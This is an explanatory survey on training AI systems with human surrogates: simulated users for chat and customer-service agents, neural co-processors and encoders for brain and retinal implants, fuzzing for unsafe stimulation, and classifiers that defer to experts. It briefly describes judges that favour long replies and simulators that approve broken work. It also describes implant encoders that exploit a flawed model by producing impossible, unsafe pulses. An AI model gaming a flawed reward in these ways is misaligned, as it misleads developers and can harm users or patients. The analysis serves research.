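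The study's headline result is a 17.6% increase in satisfaction. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 60 people. With groups that size, the difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, so chance could just about explain it. The difference in how many people found the assistant highly engaging, 63.8% against 42.6%, is somewhat less likely to be due to chance.

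CollabLLM also learned to ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions about short stories, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. The simulator was instructed to supply any details the assistant requested, so an unnecessary question during training did little harm beyond adding a few tokens. Some workers complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

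### An experiment that changed only the simulator

Suh and colleagues trained several copies of one assistant, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and changed nothing but the simulator. All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5:

- The plain role-player follows CollabLLM's instructions for acting as a user. It receives a summary of what the user wants and writes every message itself.
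- A second version starts from a real user's first message and writes the rest.
- A third version also adopts a random persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors.
- The fine-tuned simulator also starts from a real first message. Its developers trained it to predict users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It also learned when users stop.

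At each training step, the assistant held five conversations of up to five turns for each of 64 requests. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations. Two judge models scored every conversation from 0 to 10. They could see the summary of the user's goal, while the assistant had to infer the goal from the messages. GRPO, a version of the score-function estimator, then compared each score with the average for the same request, much as GitHub's training does with its eight responses. Unlike CollabLLM's method, this method gives every reply in a conversation the same credit.

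In the test with people, 283 participants worked on the same kinds of writing tasks as in the CollabLLM study. They saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better reply, and continued the conversation for at least five turns. With ties counted as half a win, the assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-player (53.4% to 61.1%).

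This study didn't include the other two role-players, so the evidence on them comes from two automatic tests. One is WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, each with a checklist for judging the reply. In the other, the assistants talked to another simulator, which none of them had encountered in training. The table gives rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulator used in training | Reward with that simulator | Reward with a new simulator | WildBench checklist items met |
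|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 61.1 | 51.1% |
| Plain role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real first message | 86.8 | 74.7 | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 83.8 | 76.8 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 82.5 | 82.8 | 61.5% |

The first column of rewards, which developers see during training, ranks the four trained assistants in the opposite order to the other two. The plain role-player is so cooperative that conversations with it score highly.

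The new simulator was also fine-tuned on WildChat, although on later conversations with different versions of ChatGPT, so it may have favoured the assistant trained with a similar simulator. But that assistant also did at least as well as the others when talking to the role-players, which it had not been trained with. Its advantage over the assistant trained with the second role-player grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on, as one would expect if each unfamiliar message took the conversation further from those the other assistant had been trained on.

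### Larger simulators, and training without one

Making the fine-tuned simulator larger helped. Assistants trained with its 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the checklist items, with most of the improvement coming between 14 and 32 billion. For the role-player with personas, Suh and colleagues switched to a newer, more capable family of models. Assistants trained with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions met 57.5% and 59.2% of the items, compared with 57.7% for the original role-player. They conclude that scaling brought no significant gain, though in a direct comparison the larger of the new role-players produced an assistant that won 53.3% of the time, plus or minus 2.7 points, a range that just excludes 50%. Either way, the more capable model wasn't a much better simulated user, plausibly because it writes more fluently without writing more like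 a person.

Real conversations can also train an assistant without a simulator. Suh and colleagues gave the assistant the beginning of a WildChat conversation, had it write the next reply, and let the judges score only that reply. This assistant met 61.0% of the checklist items and effectively tied with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, which won 50.7% of their direct comparisons. WildBench suits the simpler method because it tests the same task, a single reply to an existing conversation. In tests that used whole conversations with a simulator, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. But the user study didn't include the simpler method, so it doesn't show whether people would notice any benefit from simulating conversations over using real ones directly.

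A fine-tuned simulator may also become less accurate as training goes on. It learned how people responded to the versions of ChatGPT available in 2023 and early 2024, but the assistant's replies keep changing. Training with it also leaves out the adaptation term. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns. This limits how far errors can build up, but makes it harder to learn the value of a question that helps only much later. Refitting the simulator to new conversations would avoid this loss of accuracy, but would require involving people again.

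### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders while following company rules. The agent was the same throughout. The differences were large, as these figures for one of the simulators, GPT-4o, show:

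| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer tends to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a real one might say only that they need help with a return. Simulated customers also complain less when things go wrong. This makes the agent's job easier, and it completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. An agent trained with simulated customers would get little practice at asking for missing details or calming someone down.

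The people in this study were also role-playing, following instructions about an invented customer. Real customers with their own money at stake might differ even more from the simulators. The behavioural measures rely on word lists and simple patterns, which can misclassify individual messages.

A simulator trained on real messages can still be unrealistic in a new setting. One of the 31 simulators was UserLM-8B, which its developers had also fine-tuned on WildChat. It scored 62.0 on an overall index of similarity to people. The best simulator, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a customer, scored 76.0, and groups of human participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent, and it gave almost twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did. WildChat users mostly ask for help with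 writing or code, so the training conversations gave few examples of keeping to a long description of a customer's situation. Zhou and colleagues also tried rewriting one simulator's instructions to correct the differences they had found, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Why CollabLLM improved and the plain role-player didn't help

CollabLLM's simulator was also a role-player, and Suh and colleagues reused its instructions. CollabLLM did better with real users than its untrained version, but Suh and colleagues' assistant did not improve on its own untrained version. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

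The studies differed most in their rewards. Suh and colleagues used a helpfulness scale that Wu and colleagues had applied to single replies, only as a baseline. In simulation, it had done worse than Wu and colleagues' own reward. The same scale gave the unwanted code a higher score in the text-file example. CollabLLM's reward also compares the outcome with a known solution and penalises length, so a role-player that accepts a poor result can't raise the reward by much. Its simulator could read the complete target article and so give specific feedback on a draft, whereas the other role-player had only a short summary of the user's goal.

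The assistants also differed in size and training. CollabLLM was larger, with 8 billion parameters, and its first training conversations contained replies by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, so some of its improvement may come from imitating GPT-4o. In simulated document writing, its interactivity score rose from 46 to 68 after this imitation stage and to 92 after further training, so imitation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. CollabLLM's training also included document writing, the task its users later did, while Suh and colleagues trained on requests of every kind.

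Finally, the two studies measured different things. CollabLLM's users worked with one assistant throughout and could benefit later from a question it asked early. In the side-by-side study, participants chose between individual replies. They could prefer a mediocre draft to a useful question, and since each conversation continued from the chosen reply, neither assistant controlled its direction. CollabLLM's users also had instructions to answer the assistant's questions and share their notes gradually. These instructions were similar to the simulator's, which made the real users behave more like it.

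The side-by-side method can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won under the same conditions. The reward and GPT-4o's replies seem more important, so role-players may be useful for training when the reward is reliably connected to the result. However, neither study tested the reward and the replies separately with people. Training the smaller assistant with the plain role-player and CollabLLM's reward would show how much the reward matters. The margin of error also doesn't rule out a small benefit from the plain role-player, and its assistant beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons on WildBench.

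### Errors of the simulator and errors of the judge

A simulator's errors change which conversations take place, while a judge's errors change how they are scored. Developers can find the judge's errors by having people rate simulated conversations that the judge has already scored. To find the simulator's errors, they can have the same assistant talk to people and to the simulator, and compare what the people and the simulator write.

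Zhou and colleagues measured the judge's errors by having GPT-5.1 rate conversations between people and the customer-service agent. On scales with three to five options, it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the people did, and their willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher. It rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

A judge's errors harm training when they favour some replies over others. Adding the same amount to every reply's score does no more harm than a baseline. Suppose a short reply is worth 7 and a long one 6. A judge that adds 1 to both still scores the short one higher, but a judge that adds 1.5 to the long reply for its length scores that one higher, and training will make the assistant wordy even if the simulator is perfect.

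Because Suh and colleagues used the same judges throughout, the difference between their two trained assistants comes from the simulators. But errors by the judges may have limited both assistants. Some participants found the better assistant's replies too long, which would fit language-model judges' known preference for length. For WildBench, the researchers used three other models as judges, which protects against flaws specific to the training judges but not against flaws shared by all such models.

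A fixed rule isn't necessarily better than the judge. τ-bench's own reward checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the expected state. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

### Newer simulators and how their developers tested them

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) uses one model as both the simulator and the judge. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply. The assessment includes a rating from 1 to 5, which serves as the reward. WildChat contains no such assessments, so another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, inferred them from the conversations.

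These ratings matched those of real users only weakly, but better than role-players' ratings did. In 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing, their rank correlation with real users' ratings was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on the simulator's size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-players of the same sizes.

The assistants trained with this simulator were evaluated only on WildBench, by a language-model judge. The assistant trained on the simulator's own ratings met 41.4% of the checklist items, compared with 39.8% for one trained with a role-player and a separate judge. The main benefit was that dropping the separate judge cut computation by more than half. But without a separate judge, one misinterpretation by the simulator can spoil both the next message and the reward.

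Their results also raise doubts about how much fine-tuning the simulator helps. With a separate judge, an ordinary fine-tuned simulator improved the checklist score by only 0.8 points over a role-player. For an assistant of the same size, Suh and colleagues had found an improvement of 5.1 points over a role-player that started from real first messages. The smaller benefit could be because the newer simulators had 4 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, or because the reward came after every turn.

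Phan, Huynh and colleagues at Meta took another approach that month in *MIMESIS* (2026), training a simulator on human conversations and some users' reports of why they had written each message. They also trained it to reproduce 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify a request. They then trained agents with this simulator and tested them with nine other simulators rather than with people. The agents scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and their scores were higher with all nine simulators. The agents are therefore unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of one simulator, but all nine could differ from people in the same ways.

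Phan and colleagues also report that an agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded with real τ-bench users 63.6% of the time, and 82.4% to 84.4% when leading general-purpose models played the user. Zhou and colleagues measured the same rate with real users for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took their 63.6% from that study, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than easier users.

MIMESIS also offers a new way to assign credit to individual replies. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message, then writes a short note on how the agent could have improved its reply. A copy of the agent that can see the note recalculates how likely each word of the original reply is. Training reinforces the words that become more likely with the note more strongly than those that become less likely. Composer's hints work similarly, but these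 notes are based on the simulated user's reaction instead of coming from the developers. Adding the notes raised the average score from 29.5 to 31.1, again with simulated users. If the simulator's thoughts are unlike those of real people, the error will carry through the notes into the credit given to individual words.

Developers also need to know whether their measures of realism would catch a bad simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into user simulators, such as making the simulated user approve broken work, pursue the wrong goal or favour one agent. Of four existing sets of measures, two detected six of the faults, one detected five, and the behavioural part of the index from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none. Some measures gave higher scores to simulators that approved broken work, a fault that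 would teach an agent in training that broken work is acceptable.

The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, though they had designed it with those faults in mind. One result shows how two errors can hide each other. The normal simulator kept conversations going longer than real users did. When the researchers cut its conversations short, their length became more realistic and the measures of overall behaviour improved, even though the simulated users now left too early to check the work. A separate measure of whether each user's requirements had survived detected this fault.

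Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators with records of 351 real sessions in which people and agents built web apps, games and other products. No simulator was best at all three things they measured: ranking agents correctly, matching users' overall behaviour, and preserving each person's goals and habits. The records cover only people's responses to the original agents, so they don't show how the same people would have responded to a new one.

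## Brain implants that must learn how a nervous system responds

A brain implant outputs a pattern of electric current instead of words or a picture. The human step happens in the nervous system, where neurons respond to the current and produce a movement or something the person sees. The same current can have different effects in two people, or in one person on different days, so developers can't work out the right pattern in advance.

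One solution is to give the device a fixed rule and let the brain learn to use it. *Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (Rao, 2018) describes an experiment in which monkeys moved a temporarily paralysed wrist using a single neuron in the motor cortex. The device stimulated the muscles that bend the wrist with a current of 0.8 × (firing rate − 24) milliamps, up to 10 milliamps. The monkeys learned to raise and lower the neuron's firing rate until the wrist reached its targets. A fixed rule works for one neuron and one joint, but nobody knows how to write one for dozens of electrodes and a hand that has to grasp objects of different shapes.

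### The neural co-processor

Rao proposed a device, which he called a neural co-processor, that would learn the rule for turning brain activity into stimulation. After a stroke, for example, it would read the intention to move from a healthy part of the brain and stimulate another part beyond the damage. The device consists of two neural networks. The co-processor network, the upstream component, takes recorded brain activity and outputs a stimulation pattern. The emulator network, the human surrogate, predicts the movement that pattern will produce.

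Developers know which movement the patient should make, but not which stimulation would produce it. They therefore train the co-processor network through the frozen emulator to bring the predicted movement closer to the intended one, as Hilgard and colleagues trained their scatterplots and faces.

Nobody had tested Rao's proposal in animals or people when he made it. In *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function*, Bryan, Jiang and Rao (2023) tested it on a simulated brain. They used an existing model of three cortical areas, each with 100 artificial neurons, which other researchers had fitted to data from monkeys grasping objects. One area processes the object's shape, another passes the information on, and the third, the motor cortex, drives the muscles. Bryan and colleagues simulated strokes by silencing neurons or cutting connections.

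The co-processor stimulated the motor cortex through 16 simulated electrodes. Each electrode affected many neurons at once, and 70% of its effect carried over from one time step to the next. The emulator had to learn how these lingering effects combined with the brain's own activity.

### An emulator that predicts well but trains badly

Like the surrogates for people viewing pictures, an emulator can predict well and still give poor gradients. Bryan and colleagues found that training the co-processor could be unstable even when the emulator's prediction error was orders of magnitude smaller than the error in the movements. They suspect overfitting, because there are so many possible stimulation patterns.

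This can happen with two electrodes. Suppose the strength of a grip is 3s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the two currents. If the co-processor always makes the currents equal, the recordings show only that a current of s through both gives a grip of 2s. An emulator that has learned −s₁ + 3s₂ predicts this perfectly. But a co-processor trained with that emulator to strengthen the grip would lower s₁ and raise s₂, and both changes weaken the real grip. A recording with s₁ = 1.1 and s₂ = 0.9 would reveal the error, since the real grip is 2.4 and the emulator predicts 1.6.

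Bryan and colleagues supplied this kind of variation by adding random noise to the co-processor's weights. They trained each emulator on a mixture of stimulation patterns:

- 10% came from the current co-processor.
- 60% came from slightly altered copies of it.
- 30% were pure random noise.

Replacing the altered copies with more random noise made training slower and unstable. Random noise probably contains few patterns like the co-processor's own, which stayed nearly constant until the reach began in the plotted example. Training without the random noise did not improve the movements at all.

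Because such an emulator is accurate only near the current co-processor, the researchers trained the two networks in turn. They trained a new emulator until its error was small compared with the error in the movements, then used it to improve the co-processor. They discarded the emulator when any of three things happened:

- Its prediction error rose above a tenth of the movement error, or above a fixed limit if that was lower.
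- The movement error increased in 15 of the last 30 rounds of training.
- It had been in use for 100 rounds.

The second rule checks whether the movements are improving, so it can catch an emulator that predicts well but has the wrong slopes. Training a new emulator from scratch took no longer than retraining the old one. Keeping old data made training less stable, especially while the simulated brain was also changing.

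### What recovered after the simulated strokes

Bryan and colleagues report recoveries of 75% to 90%, on a scale where 0% is the injured brain's movement error and 100% is the healthy brain's. These figures measure how closely the muscles followed the right movement, not how many grasps would have succeeded. The untrained co-processor started below 0%, because its stimulation disturbed the movements the injured brain could still make. It quickly learned the parts of the task common to every object, such as keeping still until the signal to reach, but took much longer to learn to fit the hand to each object.

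The results depended on the injury and on whether the simulated brain was also relearning. With half the motor cortex silenced, recovery levelled off at 75% if the rest of the brain stayed fixed, and continued to rise slowly if it could relearn. With half the shape area silenced and the brain fixed, there was no significant recovery, because the co-processor couldn't read enough information about the object. When the brain relearned, recovery reached 76%.

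Bryan and colleagues say the simulated brain could have recovered almost completely from this injury by itself, so the device should not get credit for that 76%. They included the experiment to show that the co-processor could keep working while the brain changed.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence of what the co-processor contributes. The researchers cut every connection between the motor cortex and the area that sends it information about shape, then let the brain relearn before turning on the co-processor. By itself, the brain could learn only one standard grasp for all objects. The co-processor reduced the error further and restored the differences between grasps. It must have made this possible, since information about shape could reach the motor cortex only through it.

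The amount of training would be a serious problem in a patient. After the same injury, without the earlier period of relearning, the co-processor needed about 93,000 rounds to reach 85% recovery. If each round took just one five-second grasp, that would be about 129 hours of continuous grasping. When the simulated sensors gradually drifted, the co-processor needed 282,000 rounds.

Bryan and colleagues suggest sharing emulator data between patients, or training the device to produce a simple pattern of brain activity associated with dexterity instead of whole movements. The pattern would have fewer dimensions, so it should take less data to learn. But training on it would help only if the pattern causes better movement. If the pattern is a side effect of dexterity, a device could reproduce it perfectly without improving the patient's grasp.

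### When the brain and the device both learn

In what researchers call co-adaptation, the device and the brain adjust to each other, so both may correct the same mistake. Suppose a patient's hand stops 10 cm short of a cup. If the device and the brain each add 10 cm to the next reach, the hand goes 10 cm too far. If both then subtract 10 cm, it is 10 cm short again, and this can continue forever. If the device still corrects the whole error but the brain corrects only a tenth of it, the first overshoot is 1 cm, and the next reach is 0.1 cm short.

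The simulated brain was easy for the co-processor to adapt to. Bryan and colleagues deliberately made it learn more slowly than the co-processor. It learned by backpropagation, with exact information about the right muscle movements, and was trained toward the same goal as the device. Developers can't set how fast a patient learns, and a patient may also want to avoid effort or discomfort. Developers can control how fast the device changes, but a device that changes more slowly takes longer to become useful.

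Rao hopes that co-adaptation will eventually make some devices unnecessary. Connections between groups of neurons tend to strengthen when one group repeatedly fires just before the other. In a monkey experiment he cites, a device recorded spikes at one site in the motor cortex and stimulated another site a few milliseconds after each spike. After two days, the movements produced by the recorded site had shifted towards those produced by the stimulated site. A co-processor that repeatedly links an intention to a movement might strengthen the brain's own connections in the same way, so that surgeons could later remove the device.

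Training on today's movement error doesn't directly encourage stimulation that strengthens the patient's own connections. Two stimulation patterns might both halve the error, and so have the same loss, even if only one of them strengthens those connections. New emulators can account for changes in the brain after they happen, but the gradient still omits the adaptation term.

### Visual prostheses and the encoder

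Visual prostheses raise a different problem, because only the patient knows what they see. A retinal implant stimulates surviving cells in the eye, and the patient sees spots of light called phosphenes. The traditional method, known as the naive encoder, shrinks the camera image to one pixel per electrode and turns each pixel's brightness into current. But the current can also activate nerve fibres that pass near the electrode, which stretches the phosphene into a streak. The streaks vary greatly in size and shape between patients.

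In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023) built a model that predicts what a patient will see. They checked it against thousands of drawings and ratings of phosphenes by people with retinal implants. Thirteen numbers adapt the model to a particular patient. These include the size and elongation of phosphenes, how brightness grows with current, and the position and rotation of the implant.

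The researchers then trained a network, called a deep stimulus encoder, to do the reverse. It takes a target image and the patient's 13 numbers, and outputs the amplitude, frequency and pulse duration for each of 225 electrodes. The phosphene model predicts the resulting picture, and the difference between that picture and the target is passed back through the model to adjust the encoder. The training images were handwritten digits, and the 13 numbers were drawn at random, so one encoder can serve many patients.

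With the right 13 numbers, the encoder worked well in simulation. A separate classifier recognised 95.6% of the digits in the predicted pictures, against 51% with the naive encoder. But doctors can't measure all 13 numbers in a new patient, so the system has to estimate them from the patient's reactions.

### Searching by comparison

Patients find it hard to describe phosphenes precisely, but they can say which of two is closer to what they should be seeing. Granley and colleagues use these choices in a form of gradient-free search called preference-based Bayesian optimisation. It assumes that every setting φ of the 13 numbers has a hidden score g(φ), and that the patient prefers φ₁ to φ₂ with probability

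P(φ₁ preferred to φ₂) = Φ(g(φ₁) − g(φ₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two settings with equal scores each win half the time. A setting that scores 0.5 higher wins 69% of comparisons, and one that scores 1 higher wins 84%.

A statistical model called a Gaussian process keeps an estimate of g for every setting, along with its uncertainty. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores, so each answer also provides information about settings the patient hasn't tried. The search repeats four steps:

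1. Choose the setting with the highest estimated score as the champion.
2. Choose as the challenger the setting whose chance of beating the champion is most uncertain.
3. Show the patient a target image encoded with each setting, and ask which result is better.
4. Update the estimates of g.

Another comparison would be more useful when a setting's chance of beating the champion could be anywhere between 20% and 80% than when the model's estimate is already precise, for example at 10%.

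Bayesian optimisation usually works only when there are fewer than about 30 numbers to tune. The encoder reduces the count from 675 (three for each electrode) to 13. A choice between two pictures provides at most one bit of information, so 60 choices provide at most 60 bits. That is about 4.6 bits for each of the 13 numbers, enough in principle to narrow each one to about a twenty-fourth of its original range, whereas the same 60 bits spread over 675 numbers would narrow each range by only about 6%. The 13 values found also apply to every later image, while a search over the electrode settings would have to start again for each new picture.

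Granley and colleagues tested the search on 100 simulated patients:

| How the encoder gets the 13 numbers | Error in the predicted picture | Digits recognised by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing, by two different methods | 0.25 to 1.1 | 59% to 78% |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 92% |
| The true values | 0.05 | 96% |

The search took about 75 comparisons to get close to the results obtained with the true values, although the pictures were already good after 20. The search did better than an untuned encoder for 99 of the 100 patients.

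The search can partly compensate for a wrong phosphene model. In one test, when the encoder's assumptions about how much current produces a visible phosphene were wrong by up to 300%, the tuned encoder did better than one given the patient's true numbers. Some false values for the 13 numbers evidently offset the error in the model, so developers shouldn't treat the values the search finds as measurements of the patient's eye.

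### Real choices about simulated phosphenes

In *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated choices with those of 17 sighted students. The phosphene model still simulated the nervous system, with different hidden numbers for each student, and drew the pictures on an ordinary screen. The students made 60 comparisons to tune the encoder in each condition, then 39 to evaluate it.

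In the main condition, 16 of the 17 participants preferred the tuned encoder to the alternatives. All 17 did so when the assumptions about current were wrong, and 14 did when their hidden numbers lay outside the encoder's training range. In that last condition, the average preference for the tuned encoder over the naive one corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1. Participants also significantly preferred the tuned encoder to the same deep encoder with average values, which is a fairer test of the tuning because the naive encoder is a weak baseline.

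However, participants made the same choice as the earlier study's simulated user in only about half of the trials, which is the rate expected from choosing between two options at random. The error after tuning was 0.27, compared with 0.07 for simulated users. Some of the disagreement may come from pairs that were almost equally good, but that wouldn't explain why the final error was nearly four times as high.

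The instructions may be part of the explanation. The simulated user compared each picture with the exact target image, but participants knew the target only from a description such as "number eight". They could reasonably prefer a clear 8 to a blurred one that matched the original handwriting more closely. They also had to consider brightness, which the screen showed as a number because a monitor can't reproduce the glare of a real phosphene.

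If the two studies' errors are comparable, as Schoinas and colleagues treat them, 0.27 is about what the better guessing method achieved without any comparisons. Yet people preferred the tuned encoder to an untuned one, so the error measure seems to leave out something they care about. This limits how much tuning can achieve, because the developers had trained the encoder to minimise an error of this kind, and changing the 13 numbers only selects among the solutions it has already learned.

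It also shows that adding noise to a simulated user isn't enough to make it realistic. Granley and colleagues had found that the search still worked well when 48% of the simulated choices were close to random. When two thirds were close to random, the search did about as well as guessing or slightly better. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a person's consistent preference for something the simulated user ignores does not. A prosthesis should follow that preference, as long as it also leads to useful vision. The experiment didn't test whether participants could identify more digits with the encoder they preferred.

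Blind users would differ from these participants in other ways. Real phosphenes fade during stimulation, but the pictures on the screen didn't. Users also need long training to interpret what they see, so their preference on the first day may not match what helps them most a year later. The current needed to produce a phosphene can change over time. Updating the model and preparing the next pair takes about three seconds, so users could repeat the comparisons at home when their vision gets worse.

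### Recording the brain's response in a blind participant

In *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex*, published in *Neuron* in August 2026, Moure, Granley and colleagues measured a real brain's response directly. The implant they used bypasses the eye and both stimulates the visual cortex and records from it. The participant was a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight after a brain injury, according to Herrick (2026), in *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain*. Surgeons had implanted 96 electrodes, which they would remove after six months.

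The researchers trained a network to predict the brain activity that follows a stimulation pattern. Its input included the activity just before the stimulation, because the same current has different effects depending on the state of the cortex. For example, if a pulse produces a response of 10 when the cortex is quiet and 30 when it is active, a model without this information can do no better than predict 20. Including it also lets the model recommend more current when the cortex is quiet.

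They then used the model in two ways to find stimulation that would produce a chosen pattern of activity. One was to train a second network to invert the model, much like the retinal encoder. This network gives an answer immediately, so it suits a device that has to work in real time. The other was to start from a trial pattern of stimulation, backpropagate the difference between predicted and desired activity to the stimulation settings, and adjust those settings repeatedly. This takes longer for each target but can be more precise.

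When the researchers tried the resulting patterns in the participant, both methods reached their targets more accurately than conventional methods, with less current. This is stronger evidence than accurate prediction alone, because a model with the wrong slopes would have led to poor patterns. What the participant saw also became more consistent.

However, the method could only produce patterns of activity within a small, low-dimensional part of the possible range, because neurons in the cortex tend to be active in certain combinations. If the activity of two groups of neurons always rises and falls together, no current will activate one group without the other. Knowing this helps developers work out whether the method failed to produce a pattern because the pattern was impossible or because the model was poor.

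The recordings also divide the human step into two parts, from current to brain activity and from brain activity to what the person sees. If the participant sees the wrong thing, developers can check whether the stimulation failed to produce the target activity or the target itself was wrong. This makes credit assignment easier than with the retinal implant, where they have only the patient's answer. The participant reported whether he saw a phosphene and, in some experiments, its shape, size, brightness and colour. The recorded activity predicted these reports substantially better than the stimulation settings did.

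But the targets were patterns of brain activity, and matching them is a different goal from showing the participant a chosen picture, even when it makes phosphenes more consistent. To do that, developers would need to know which activity produces which image. They can't simply build the image from one phosphene per electrode, because electrodes interact, as UC Santa Barbara's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* explains.

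The study shows in one participant that this kind of control is possible in a human brain. Many trials with the same man can show how reliably it works for him, but not how often it would work for others, such as people who have been blind for decades or whose blindness has another cause. A six-month implant also can't show whether the method would keep working for years. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) described related work in which two blind people recognised shapes, movements and some letters with implants that adapted to their neural responses.

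Stimulation may also change the visual system. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) reports improved visual function after microstimulation of this part of the brain. If a participant's own vision improves during a study, better results in later sessions may not mean the device has learned better patterns. Alternating between old and new patterns within a session would help to separate the two effects.

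### Unsafe stimulation

A bad message from an implant can do more damage than a confusing chart. Too much charge can injure tissue, so implants have strict limits. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing the brain*, tested whether encoders for retinal and cortical implants respect such limits. For the retinal implant, they checked four:

- Each pulse has two phases, and both must fit within one cycle. At 100 pulses a second a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, so two phases of 6 milliseconds are physically impossible.
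- The charge at one electrode must stay below 0.628 microcoulombs. A current of 500 microamps delivers 0.5 microcoulombs in 1 millisecond, which is allowed, but 1.0 in 2 milliseconds, which isn't.
- The total current at any moment must stay below 6 milliamps. Eighty electrodes at 100 microamps each would exceed this, even if every electrode were within its own charge limit.
- At most 100 electrodes may be active at once.

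Downing and colleagues used fuzzing, a software testing method that repeatedly alters a program's inputs to look for failures. They rotated, blurred and distorted images, ran them through the encoder, and checked the resulting stimulation. Their best methods altered an image further if it produced a new range of outputs or came closer to a limit. This finds a greater variety of failures, rather than thousands of versions of the same one.

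The retinal encoder of Granley and colleagues produced more than 500,000 violations, consisting of impossible pulses and excessive charge. The search was designed to find failures, so the count doesn't show how often they would occur in everyday use. But the violations reveal a gap in the training, because the phosphene model predicts a picture even for a pulse that no device could deliver, and the encoder could reduce its error by using such pulses. Downing and colleagues found that the usual validation loss did not reveal these violations.

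Adding penalties to the training reduced some problems but sometimes made others worse. Compared with a similar encoder without penalties, one with a penalty on long pulses had fewer charge violations but exceeded the total current limit more often. Penalising both duration and frequency reduced impossible pulses but increased charge violations. All three cortical encoders also had violations.

Real implants normally have software that reduces or blocks unsafe stimulation, which can interfere with learning if the encoder's developers don't account for it. Suppose a patient compares two settings, and the implant reduces both to the same safe pattern. The patient sees no difference and has to guess, but the search records the guess as a preference. Applying the same limits to the encoder's output before each comparison would let the search detect identical patterns and choose a different pair.

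## Classifiers that share cases with an expert

A brain implant always works through the patient's nervous system, but a classifier can decide many cases on its own. A hospital might let software judge the clear-cut tissue slides and send the rest to a pathologist. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) studies how to train such a system. Its upstream component is a query policy q, which decides for each case x whether to ask the expert. Its downstream component is a predictor m, which gives the final answer and can use the expert's answer h if there is one. Each question to the expert has a cost c.

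Developers can train the predictor and the query policy separately or together. In the separate version, which Wilder and colleagues call "fixed", developers first make the predictor as accurate as possible by itself and then fit a query policy to it. In the joint version, they train both to improve the whole team's performance. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of the field, describes these as the two standard designs.

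### The less accurate model can make the better team

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, A and B, and developers have to choose between two models:

| | Kind A | Kind B | Accuracy alone | Team accuracy with perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | – |
| Model 1 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 82.5% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 90% |

In both teams, the expert should take the kind A cases and the model should take kind B. Model 1's strength is in kind A, which doesn't help its team because the expert handles those cases anyway. Separate training would still produce Model 1, since it is more accurate alone.

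The comparison also depends on the value of the expert's time. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the team's score and each question to the expert subtracts c. The team with model 2 then averages 0.90 − 0.5c per case. The expert is only 5 percentage points better than model 1 on kind A, so the team with model 1 stops asking once c exceeds 0.05 and then averages 0.80. Model 2 is therefore the better choice as long as c is less than 0.20.

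### Making the decision to ask differentiable

A decision to ask or not to ask has no useful derivative. Wilder and colleagues let q take any value between 0 and 1 during training and compute the loss of a blended answer:

loss(y, q · h + (1 − q) · m(x)) + c · q

Here y is the right answer, and h and m(x) are probabilities for each possible answer, with h giving 100% to the one the expert chose. Averaging the two losses instead of the two answers would have been more obvious, but it often made training unstable.

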